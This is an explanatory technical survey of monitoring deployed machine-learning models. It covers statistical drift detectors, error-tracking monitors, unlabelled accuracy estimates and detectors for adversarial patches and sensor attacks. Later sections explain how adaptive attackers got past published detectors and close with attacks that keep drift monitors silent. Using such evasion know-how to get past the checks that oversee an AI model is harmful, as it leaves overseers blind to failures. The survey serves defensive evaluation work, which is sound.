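The population stability index (PSI), popular in credit scoring, covers one feature at a time. An engineer divides the reference values of a feature, such as image brightness, into ten bins that each hold a tenth of the images, and then works out what share of the new images falls into each bin. If eᵢ is the old share in bin i and aᵢ is the new share, then

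PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

No term in the PSI can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. If one bin doubles from 10 to 20 per cent and two others halve to 5 per cent, it is 0.14. A common rule is to raise an alarm at 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test also checks one feature at a time. At every brightness level, it compares the shares of old and new images that are darker, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 30 per cent of the training images but 50 per cent of this week's are darker than some level, the gap is at least 0.2. The threshold depends on how large a gap chance alone could produce. With a large reference sample and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it is about 0.19 for a batch of 50 images and 0.10 for 200. PSI's usual threshold is 0.2 for any batch size.

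Tests of single features can miss a change in how features go together, for instance if bright images used to come from high altitude and now come from low altitude. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It uses a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two records from 1 (identical) down to almost 0 (far apart):

MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new records

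If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. To judge whether a score is too high, the software pools the records, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split scores at least as high. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) can use the same procedure. Its score estimates the squared difference between the two probability densities, added up over all possible records.

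Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it can't tell them apart, the two samples are probably alike. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Practitioners call this method adversarial validation, although it involves no attacker.

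### Thirty days in which nothing changed

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran all five detectors on the Adult Income dataset, about 30,000 US census records with 14 features such as age and occupation. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a random batch with the data it came from, so any alarm was false. In a second test, Singh gradually shifted one feature, age, by 5 to 20 years over ten days. The results are averages over five repetitions, and the drift tests used batches of 200.

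| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Same, batches of 200 | Same, batches of 500 | Drift days with an alarm, 5-year shift | Same, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | never |
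| Classifier | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |

PSI fails on small batches because of its formula. Even when nothing has changed, random variation gives a ten-bin PSI an average value of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. At 50 records, a typical feature is therefore close to the threshold of 0.2 on a typical day, and with 14 features at least one will nearly always cross it. Columns with rare categories, such as country of origin, probably make this worse. PSI still raised false alarms on 12.2 days out of 30 at 150 records, but raised none at 300 or more.

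MMD had few false alarms but never detected the change in age. Singh attributes the missed detections to the default kernel settings. One possible reason is that the dataset includes a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands. Unless the engineer rescales the columns, a 20-year change in age hardly affects the distance between two records.

Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms for KS, LSDD and MMD, with some loss of sensitivity. His tables don't support either claim. At all ten batch sizes, each detector has the same number of false alarms with the correction as without it, and the drift results cover only the uncorrected versions.

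The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. A detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate should raise about 75 false alarms in the 1,500 days that Singh simulated across all batch sizes and repetitions. LSDD raised 17 and MMD raised 9. KS raised 11, although 14 separate tests at 5 per cent could produce a false alarm on up to half of all days. One of the software libraries that Singh used, alibi-detect, applies a Bonferroni correction to its KS detector by default, which may explain the KS figures. It wouldn't explain the MMD and LSDD figures, because those detectors run one test on all the features together and so need no correction. (Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.) The experiment therefore doesn't show the benefits or drawbacks of the correction.

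The warning about PSI should hold well beyond this dataset, because the arithmetic applies to any ten-bin feature. The ranking of the detectors is much less certain, because Singh tested one table of data and shifted one column, which suits a test that examines columns separately. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on three other datasets, using batches of 50 and a permitted false alarm rate of 10 per cent. A classifier that distinguished old data from new detected the shift between hospitals in heart disease records 98 per cent of the time, but it detected the shift in photographs that differed subtly from the training set only 4 per cent of the time, which is below the permitted false alarm rate. A version of MMD with a trained kernel detected the shift 27 per cent of the time in the heart records, 5 per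 cent in the photographs and 69 per cent in microscope slides of tissue.

Singh's simulated days are also independent random draws from one fixed dataset. Real data vary with weekends, seasons and public holidays, which can set off a drift detector without doing any harm, so false alarms are likely to be more common in the field. The experiment measured how well detectors pick up a rise in people's average age. It didn't include a model that predicts income, so it is unknown whether that rise would have made any predictions worse.

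### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Monitors that judge one input at a time can also detect change without reliably detecting errors. Many of them look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data, on the assumption that these are the ones the model will get wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, and that success at spotting unusual inputs can give a false sense of safety.

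Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine sets of unusual ones. Three of the nine showed things that the model had no category for, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial examples. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected every unusual image and accepted all the others.

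The perfect detector did best with unfamiliar objects, which the model cannot classify correctly. But in at least half of those cases it missed more than 7 per cent of the model's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It missed a larger share with altered images and adversarial examples, and there it also rejected many correct answers. For example, one classifier was right on 93.7 per cent of unaltered images and 80.4 per cent of moderately brightened ones, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would be wrong about four times out of five.

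The figure of 7 per cent makes the perfect detector look better than it would in the field, because unusual images made up a large part of each test. If only 1 image in 100 showed an unfamiliar object, and the model got 6.3 per cent of the other images wrong, as this classifier did, the perfect detector would catch only about 14 per cent of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues also tested six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the measure used. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of activity inside the network for each class during training and rejects inputs that produce activity outside that range. It caught the largest share of the model's errors but was not the best at detecting unusual inputs. Fitting a simple version of this monitor only on training images the model had classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with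 almost no loss of precision.

A monitor can flag an unusual input before any ground truth about it exists. If a new type of vehicle appears tomorrow, nobody can yet measure the drone detector's error rate on it, but images of the vehicle may look unusual from the first frame. Designers may also want an alarm about an unusual image that the model happens to get right, since they have no evidence that it will get the next one right.

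This reply answers less of the objection than it seems to, because the monitors that Guérin and colleagues favour don't need ground truth in the field either. Engineers fit these monitors on training data, often with the same techniques, and need ground truth only to compare monitors before release, when they have it. The reply is strongest for conditions where nobody has collected and labelled data, because engineers can't measure how well a monitor catches errors there.

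Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, use both kinds of monitor in their runway system, one for unusual images and one for signs of error. Keeping the two separate seems right, because an alarm about an unusual input is a reason to doubt that the tests before release still apply, but it is little help in estimating how many answers are wrong.

### Raising an alarm only when accuracy falls

Where correct answers do arrive, even late, a monitor can measure the damage directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, introduced a method for doing this continuously. The engineer chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy, and a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm. Then:

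1. Before deployment, measure the model's error rate on a labelled sample from normal conditions and compute an upper confidence bound U, which the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ/2.
2. After deployment, whenever a correct answer arrives, update the average error rate since deployment and compute a lower confidence bound L on it.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

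If the average error rate never rises beyond the tolerance, the probability that this monitor ever raises an alarm is at most δ, however long it runs. A false alarm can happen only if one of the two bounds is wrong, and each is wrong with probability at most δ/2.

An ordinary confidence bound wouldn't work in step 2, because its stated error rate holds only if the engineer checks it once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas recomputed a standard 90 per cent bound after each new observation, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10 per cent of runs. Dividing δ among all the checks restores the guarantee but makes the monitor slower to detect real problems.

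Their solution uses bounds that hold at all times at once. These can be understood as a series of bets by a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the error rate is above 5 per cent, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 5 per cent. If the rate is really 5 per cent or less, the chance that the gambler's fortune ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. A fortune of £20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is above 5 per cent, however often the fortune is checked. L is the highest error rate that such bets have ruled out so far. For data that keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that also holds at all times at once.

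The guarantee assumes only that the loss from a single mistake has a maximum and that the examples are independent. The data can drift in any way, including a change in the correct answers themselves, such as the decision about burnt-out wrecks.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, tolerating a rise in errors of up to 10 percentage points. Some distortions were harmless, and only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, though to a person this looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, which counted as wrong if it left out the right label. Only the heaviest fog consistently raised errors beyond a tolerance of 5 points. A drift detector could easily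 have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

A rival method, also tested, uses correct answers to check whether the data have changed in any way. It behaved much the same under a slow drift that left accuracy almost intact as under one that reduced it substantially. Having correct answers is therefore not enough if the statistic measures something other than loss of accuracy.

Even with the guarantee, the method can miss falls in accuracy that are larger than the engineer wanted to accept. In simulations with 1,000 labelled examples from normal conditions, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points added to that margin, a fall of 6 or 7 points will usually go unreported however long the system runs.

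Averaging over the whole period since deployment further delays detection. Suppose a model works normally for 10,000 checked examples and then its error rate jumps by 20 percentage points. Even if the monitor measures the average exactly, the average doesn't rise by 5 points until another 3,333 examples have come in, compared with 333 if the jump had come after 1,000 normal examples.

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest shortening the wait by starting a fresh test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test detects a change. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen. The average time until the first is at least 1/δ observations, so δ has to be very small to keep them rare. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another detection method to the same problem and shows that the expected delay gets shorter as the rise in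 error gets larger. This is useful because users most need quick warning of the worst failures.

### Making a few correct answers go further

Checking answers takes people's time. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of checks by having a second model label extra examples. They don't need to trust the second model, because a small number of true labels corrects its bias. In its simplest form, their estimate at each step is

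error rate = apparent error on unchecked examples + (true error on checked examples − apparent error on checked examples)

Here "apparent error" is how often the deployed model disagrees with the second model. If the two disagree on 12 per cent of unchecked frames and 13 per cent of checked ones, but the deployed model is wrong on 10 per cent of the checked frames, the estimate is 12 + (10 − 13), or 9 per cent. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is. If the second model is good, the estimate also varies less from step to step, so the lower bound L rises sooner after a real failure. Zhang and colleagues multiply both apparent errors by a weight adjusted using past data, so a poor second model counts for less.

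The monitor then follows the same steps as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and has the same kind of guarantee. In the experiments, it received 1 true label and 15 unlabelled examples at each time step.

- For photographs with steadily increasing noise, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, against about step 800 for the method that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no true labels didn't raise an alarm during the experiment.
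- For a small language model answering questions, Zhang and colleagues switched to harder questions at step 200. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

In the question test, the alarm came sooner when a better second model supplied the labels, on average at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, compared with step 509 with the weakest. Stronger models are now available and should help further where they can answer correctly.

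The savings are modest. In the question test, the model's answers got worse at step 200, and even the faster alarm came about 300 human-checked answers later. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a generous 25 per cent probability of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. In trials where the model hadn't become worse, the false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

### Estimating accuracy with no correct answers

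A monitor that isn't given the correct answers has to infer errors from the model's behaviour, most simply from the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A calibrated model's average confidence is therefore an estimate of its accuracy. If the drone's detector is calibrated and draws 1,000 boxes with an average confidence of 0.8, about 800 should contain vehicles. This estimate does not cover vehicles the detector missed.

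Confidence calibrated on old data may not match accuracy on new data. If fog makes a detector wrong more often without making it less confident, its estimated accuracy stays high while its actual accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues point out that monitors without labels need assumptions about calibration to guarantee their false alarm rate, and that these assumptions are difficult to check. Confidence is more useful alongside a few true labels. When Zhang and colleagues used the deployed model's own confidence in place of a second model, their alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

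Disagreement between models is another clue. Several models can fit the training data equally well and still differ on data unlike it, because training didn't determine their outputs there. Nguyen and colleagues use this disagreement in a monitor called D3M, which works in three stages.

1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, so that the engineer can draw many slightly different versions of the model from it.
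2. **Calibrate.** Take a random batch of normal inputs, draw many versions, and record the share of inputs on which each version disagrees with the main model. Keep the highest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how high the maximum normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it falls in the top 10 per cent of the normal values, or whatever share the engineer chooses.

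The deployed monitor needs neither correct answers nor the training data, which matters for hospitals that can't share patient records. It also needs little computing power.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to make models worse, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The table compares it with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that must keep the training data and retrain a model for every check.

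| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

D3M does well on the slides, but its results on the heart records are unstable. The detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 inputs, and at 50 inputs its standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points, so training the monitor once could produce a good one or a poor one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the noise and say that D3M needs more careful tuning than other methods.

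They also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 stayed about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell clearly. D3M and every other method in the comparison detected the problem, so this test shows only that D3M matches the others when the change is large. The results for later years are more valuable because they show a monitor raising few false alarms during a real change that didn't harm accuracy.

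Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the false alarm rate for harmless shifts stays close to the chosen level, and that detection is reliable if disagreement on the new data is high enough. The proofs apply to an idealised version that searches every model fitting the training data, but the working version samples only some of them. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the correct answer for any input hasn't changed.

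Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method can fail even then. If the main model is poor, other models may disagree with it as much on normal data as on the new data. The monitor then has little power to detect a harmful shift, however many inputs it receives. This is less likely with a more accurate main model, so the monitor is least dependable for inaccurate models, which most need monitoring.

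D3M's permitted false alarm rate of 10 per cent applies to each batch, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's δ covers the whole life of the monitor. A hospital that checked one batch a day with D3M would get about three false alarms a month.

### Which changes are worth repairing

Estimates of accuracy also depend on why the data changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that records it. Its example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops because people are listening less, more of them will probably leave. If it drops because a database failed to match users to their listening history, subscribers are no more likely to leave than before, but the model receives false zeros. A drift detector may raise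 the same alarm in both cases.

Leest and colleagues tested two standard ways to estimate a model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new data, which makes sense if the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and uses that record's label, which makes sense if only the way the data are recorded has changed. They compared both methods with assuming that performance had stayed the same, and measured the error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of cases found.

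| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database matching | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the change it assumes, but when the cause is different or mixed, it does worse than assuming no change.

They instead recreate both kinds of change on old data with known correct answers. If 60 per cent of ages are missing this week, they delete the same share of ages from the old records, use the columns that still work to reweight those records to match the current mix of customers, and run the model on the result to estimate its accuracy. On the streaming data with simulated missing values, the estimate was off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method usually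 did best across their datasets, but for one measure of performance on loan data, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

The same test can show which alarms are worth an engineer's time. Leest and colleagues followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while the correct answers arrived 37 days late. They found that the size of a change in the data was a poor guide to what to repair. In week 6, the failure to match users to their profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in how the software coded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

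The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons not captured in the monitored data. And it depends on records of what the software did, such as whether each database match succeeded. In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues assumed that engineers had identified every fault correctly. When the researchers introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates became less accurate with each one missed.

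## Laboratory tests of detectors for attacks on cameras and other sensors

Unlike fog or a database fault, an attacker can study the monitor and change the attack until no alarm sounds, so a detection rate measured on known attacks may not hold for new ones. Detectors look for signs of tampering in the model's answers and internal activity, in the picture, in how a scene changes over time, or in the series of inputs someone sends. Many of them do well in their developers' tests but much worse once an attacker knows how they work.

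### Comparing an input with a simplified copy

The pixel changes in an adversarial example are often so finely tuned that a slight disturbance ruins them. A method called feature squeezing makes use of this:

1. Make a simplified copy of the image, for instance by blurring it slightly or cutting 256 brightness levels to 16.
2. Run the model on the original and on the copy.
3. Measure how far apart the two answers are. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.05 on the original and 0.85 on the copy, the gap is 0.8.
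4. Raise an alarm if the gap is larger than it is for, say, 95 per cent of normal images.

An engineer can set up feature squeezing without examples of attacks, but its results vary a lot from one attack to another. In a comparison in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), it caught 93 and 91 per cent of the images altered by two kinds of attack but did poorly on two others. It probably did poorly there because some alterations survive the simplification, so the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

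Other monitors measure how far the network's internal activity is from its usual range, much as Outside-the-Box does. Some developers instead train a second network to distinguish the activity caused by altered images from that caused by normal ones, so the monitor's performance depends on which attacks were in its training data.

### Comparing a model's behaviour with its predicted competence

MindfuL, made by the defence company BAE Systems, also uses internal activity, but it takes account of the conditions the model is working in. BAE developed it for DARPA's *CAML*, short for Competency-Aware Machine Learning, a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency wants learning systems to be aware of their own competence. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, explain how it works:

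1. During training, sort the network's patterns of activity into groups, called strategies. Learn which conditions, such as darkness or rain, go with which strategy and with what accuracy.
2. In use, work out the current conditions from the input and predict the strategy and the accuracy.
3. Compare the predicted strategy with the actual one. If darkness normally goes with strategy 1 and the network is using strategy 8, which it otherwise uses only in sunshine, its answer is suspect.

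BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) includes a sample message telling the user that the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80 per cent accuracy, and recommending manual override. This output is unusually helpful to an end-user because it gives both the reason for the alert and a fallback.

Planer and Sierchio tested MindfuL on a network that judged the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, using 80,000 computer-generated images. MindfuL predicted the network's strategy correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 100 per cent of the time when it predicted a range of likely strategies instead of one. A monitor that raised an alarm at every wrong single prediction would therefore give a false alarm on about one normal image in ten. Predicting a range avoids those false alarms but gives an attacker more ways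 to avoid detection.

Judah, Sierchio and Planer (2023), in *Detection of adversarial attacks on machine learning systems*, then used the predicted performance and strategy to look for several types of attack. The 90 and 100 per cent figures come from ordinary conditions, so they don't show how many attacks MindfuL would catch. In principle, it should detect attacks that push the network into a strategy that doesn't fit the conditions, but miss those that leave it in the expected strategy.

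### Looking for patches

An adversarial patch is usually easy for a person to see, so software might be able to find it without knowing anything about the vision model. AutoDetect, from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, takes this approach. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained theirs on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The rest of the method is simple:

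1. Compare the rebuilt image with the original and record the error at each pixel.
2. Average the error over every square of 25 by 25 pixels.
3. Take the worst square in the image, and raise an alarm if its error is extreme by the standard of clean images.

Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, mostly taken from the ground. They digitally blended a colourful patch 25 pixels wide into images of 320 by 320 pixels, covering 0.6 per cent of the picture. Each test image appeared once with the patch and once without. Their detector told patched images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94 on the military images and 0.97 on two sets of everyday photographs. On the military images, an existing patch detector scored 0.90, and a method for finding faults in factory products scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

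An AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't give the false alarm rate at any one of them. But for one of the everyday sets, Liezenga and colleagues report that AutoDetect classified 95 per cent of images correctly at a chosen threshold. Because half the images were clean, the false alarm rate and the share of patches missed must add up to 10 per cent. If each is 5 per cent and one drone frame in 1,000 contains a patch, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms will be right.

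AutoDetect's task is easier than that, because its designers meant it to screen training images for poisoning before engineers build a model. Poisoned images have to be common to do much harm. When 30 per cent of the military training images carried a patch and a false label, at most 39 per cent of patched test images fooled the resulting model. With the same assumed error rates, about 89 per cent of AutoDetect's alarms on such a training set would be correct. Poisoning on that scale would also be easy to notice, because it made the model noticeably worse on clean images.

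AutoDetect performs badly on small patches. On everyday photographs, its AUC was 0.53 for a patch 15 pixels wide and 0.50, equivalent to guessing, for one 10 pixels wide. Averaging over 15-pixel squares raised the AUC for the 15-pixel patch to 0.83, but the defender must then guess the patch size in advance. Patches are small in aerial images. If a 4.5-metre car is 40 pixels long, a 1.2-metre sheet on its roof is about 11 pixels long.

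*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) looks for patches in the activity of the vision model's first layer. It marks the points with activity above a threshold, groups neighbouring points into clusters, and repeats this at many rising thresholds. As the threshold rises, the number and spread of the clusters change differently in patched images than in unpatched ones, and a small classifier learns to recognise the difference. An attacker can tune a patch to look normal at one threshold, but doing so at all of them should be harder. SpaNN was right at least 86 per cent of the time for models that draw boxes around objects and 97 per cent for models that label whole images, however many patches the attacker used.

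Results like these depend on how closely the test patches resemble the ones used in training. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained each detector on one patch and tested it on that patch and nine others. The best detector was about 99 per cent accurate on the familiar patch. On new patches, the best average accuracy was 80 per cent on one set of photographs and 77 per cent on another. Random noise in the images lowered these averages by another 5 or 6 points. The classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those whose accuracy fell most. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores on known patches give a false sense of security, which seems right, since an attacker can always print a new patch.

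### Checking consistency over time and between sensors

Real objects don't blink out of existence. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, use this in a defence for self-driving cars, which reacts when a tracked object vanishes abruptly:

1. A tracker predicts where each object should appear in the next frame and how large it should be.
2. When an object's box disappears, the tracker checks whether the box had been shrinking, as it does when something recedes or moves out of sight. If not, the object goes on a watch list.
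3. If the vision model finds the object again within three frames, the system treats the gap as an ordinary lapse.
4. Otherwise it runs up to ten randomly varied versions of the vision model, one after another, and restores the object if one of them finds it where the tracker expects it.
5. If none of them finds it for some time, the system issues a warning and switches the extra models off.

Wu and colleagues put a printed patch on a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. In every frame between 8 and 4 metres, the undefended model failed to detect the sign correctly. With the defence, the attack succeeded in about 6 per cent of frames over the whole approach. The defence helped less in a third party's vehicle security challenge, which used a wide-angle camera on a car travelling at 20 km/h. There the attack succeeded in 72 to 76 per cent of frames without the defence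 and about 34 per cent with it.

Checking for vanished objects takes very little computing. On a small onboard computer, the system processed 69 frames a second in normal driving, compared with 5 when all ten versions ran all the time. The three-frame wait is a compromise between detection delay and false alarms. With a one-frame wait, the attack succeeded in 3 per cent of frames, but nearly every momentary error by the vision model triggered the defence. With a five-frame wait, the attack succeeded in 8 per cent. These tests measured how much the defence reduces an attack's success. A buyer would also need to know how often the defence is triggered during ordinary driving, when there is no attack.

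The method works only for objects that the model has detected at least once. It suits a stop sign, which the car sees from a distance before the patch takes effect. But when a drone flies over a ridge and first sees a truck, the truck's patch may already be working, and the method would miss the attack because the model had not started tracking the truck.

A second sensor can help in that case. The monitor places detections from a colour camera and a thermal camera on one map and raises an alarm when one camera detects an object that the other misses for several frames. It can similarly check satellite navigation against the drone's motion sensors, because a position that jumps a kilometre while the drone flies steadily must be wrong. The attacker then has to fool two sensors that work on different physical principles, and printer ink that confuses a colour camera has little effect on a thermal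 image. But mismatches are also common without an attack, since a thermal camera can miss a parked truck once it cools, and cameras knocked slightly out of line produce mismatches across the whole scene.

### Watching for signs of probing

An attacker without a copy of the model can build an adversarial example by sending the model an image, looking at the answer, changing the image slightly and trying again, often thousands of times. A query-history monitor stores a compact fingerprint of each image it receives and compares it with earlier ones. Too many near-duplicates suggest that someone is probing the model. Unlike the other detectors, this one can raise an alarm before the attacker has an image that works.

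*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also uses changes in the model's class probabilities over a series of queries as evidence of an attack. An attack designed to get past such monitors still produced adversarial examples, but only with substantial noise. The researchers argue that this much noise defeats the purpose of the attack, which is true if a person looks at the images, but the noise matters less if a service processes them without human review.

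A monitor that searches query history for near-duplicate images is poorly suited to the drone, because successive video frames are nearly identical and the monitor would flag the drone's own camera as an attacker. It is more useful for an online service that receives unrelated images from many customers, although a customer who uploads bursts of similar holiday photos could still cause false alarms.

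### What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attacker move last in an adaptive attack. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may try again.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner examined ten early detectors from seven papers. Six were significantly less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

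Good first results were misleading for two of the ten detectors. Both used networks trained to recognise altered images, and both caught about 98 per cent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. When the attacker did know, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the image had to be only about 10 per cent larger than before. On small colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't know about the detectors, they could catch 70 per cent of attacks only with a false alarm rate of 40 per cent.

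Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences, including several detectors, and got past all of them.

- One detector compared the model's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71 per cent, which fell to zero.
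- A speech monitor checked whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matched the start of the full transcript. Every attack got past it, and the typical change to the sound wave grew only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.
- A set of specially trained detectors had come with such a careful evaluation that Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

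The noise detector flagged none of the altered images but did flag some ordinary ones. It therefore classified altered images as normal more often than ordinary images, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence of an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences for their variety and reported every result, so they didn't pick easy targets. All but one of the development teams replied, and those teams accepted that the attacks worked. The study shows that developers are poor judges of their own defences, even when they try to attack them honestly. That fits with Tramèr's later proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. As Tramèr and colleagues say, the study doesn't show that the underlying ideas are worthless.

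#### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive tests are now common but far from universal. Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on three fixed patches, and Kumar and Agarwal used ready-made patches designed to fool image classifiers, not to evade a patch detector. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) reports average detection accuracy of more than 80 per cent across nine standard attacks, but that average is of little use for predicting performance against a tailored attack. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did test SpaNN against an adaptive attacker, and they attribute its resistance to its use of many thresholds.

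*Learning to Verify* (2026) trains its detector on attacks aimed at the detector itself. *USAD* (2026) checks whether a batch of images as a whole looks altered. Wu and colleagues attacked the version of AdROD that always runs all ten models.

| Detector | Result under adaptive attack | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Verify* | 54% of attacks get past, at a 5% false alarm rate | 99.8% get past without the special training |
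| *USAD* | Detects 82% of batches of 10, at about a 5% false alarm rate | Detects more when the attack isn't adaptive |
| AdROD, always on | Attack succeeds in up to 26% of cases | About 20% for an ordinary patch; 73% with no defence |

The detector in the first row is a real improvement on those of 2017 but is still far from reliable. It catches 46 per cent of adaptive attacks with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about nine. If 1 image in 10,000 is an attack, about one alarm in a thousand will be correct. The improvement comes from training on adaptive attacks. A version without the "signatures" in the paper's title did even better under adaptive attack.

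USAD accumulates evidence, as CUSUM does, so its detection rate improves as the batch grows. It is therefore better suited to detecting a sustained attack than a single altered image.

AdROD lost the least, partly because the attacker, who knew the whole design, couldn't know which random versions of the model the car would generate next. Keeping those versions secret is realistic if the car generates the random numbers itself. The adaptive tests didn't cover the tracking step that starts the defence when an object vanishes, and an attacker could target that step instead.

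*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the whole record and concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models. This conclusion covers all kinds of defences, including those that make the model itself more robust. The evidence supports a narrower use for monitors, which can catch attackers who use ready-made methods or don't know which defences they face, and can make a well-informed attacker's work harder. A lack of alerts shouldn't reassure anyone who has reason to expect a capable attacker.

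### Attacks on the monitor itself

#### Keeping it silent

Sometimes an attacker needs to fool only the monitor, because changes in the world or another attack will cause the system to fail. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows how to construct data streams that drift without setting off commonly used drift detectors, because the drift follows a pattern that the detectors' comparisons can't register.

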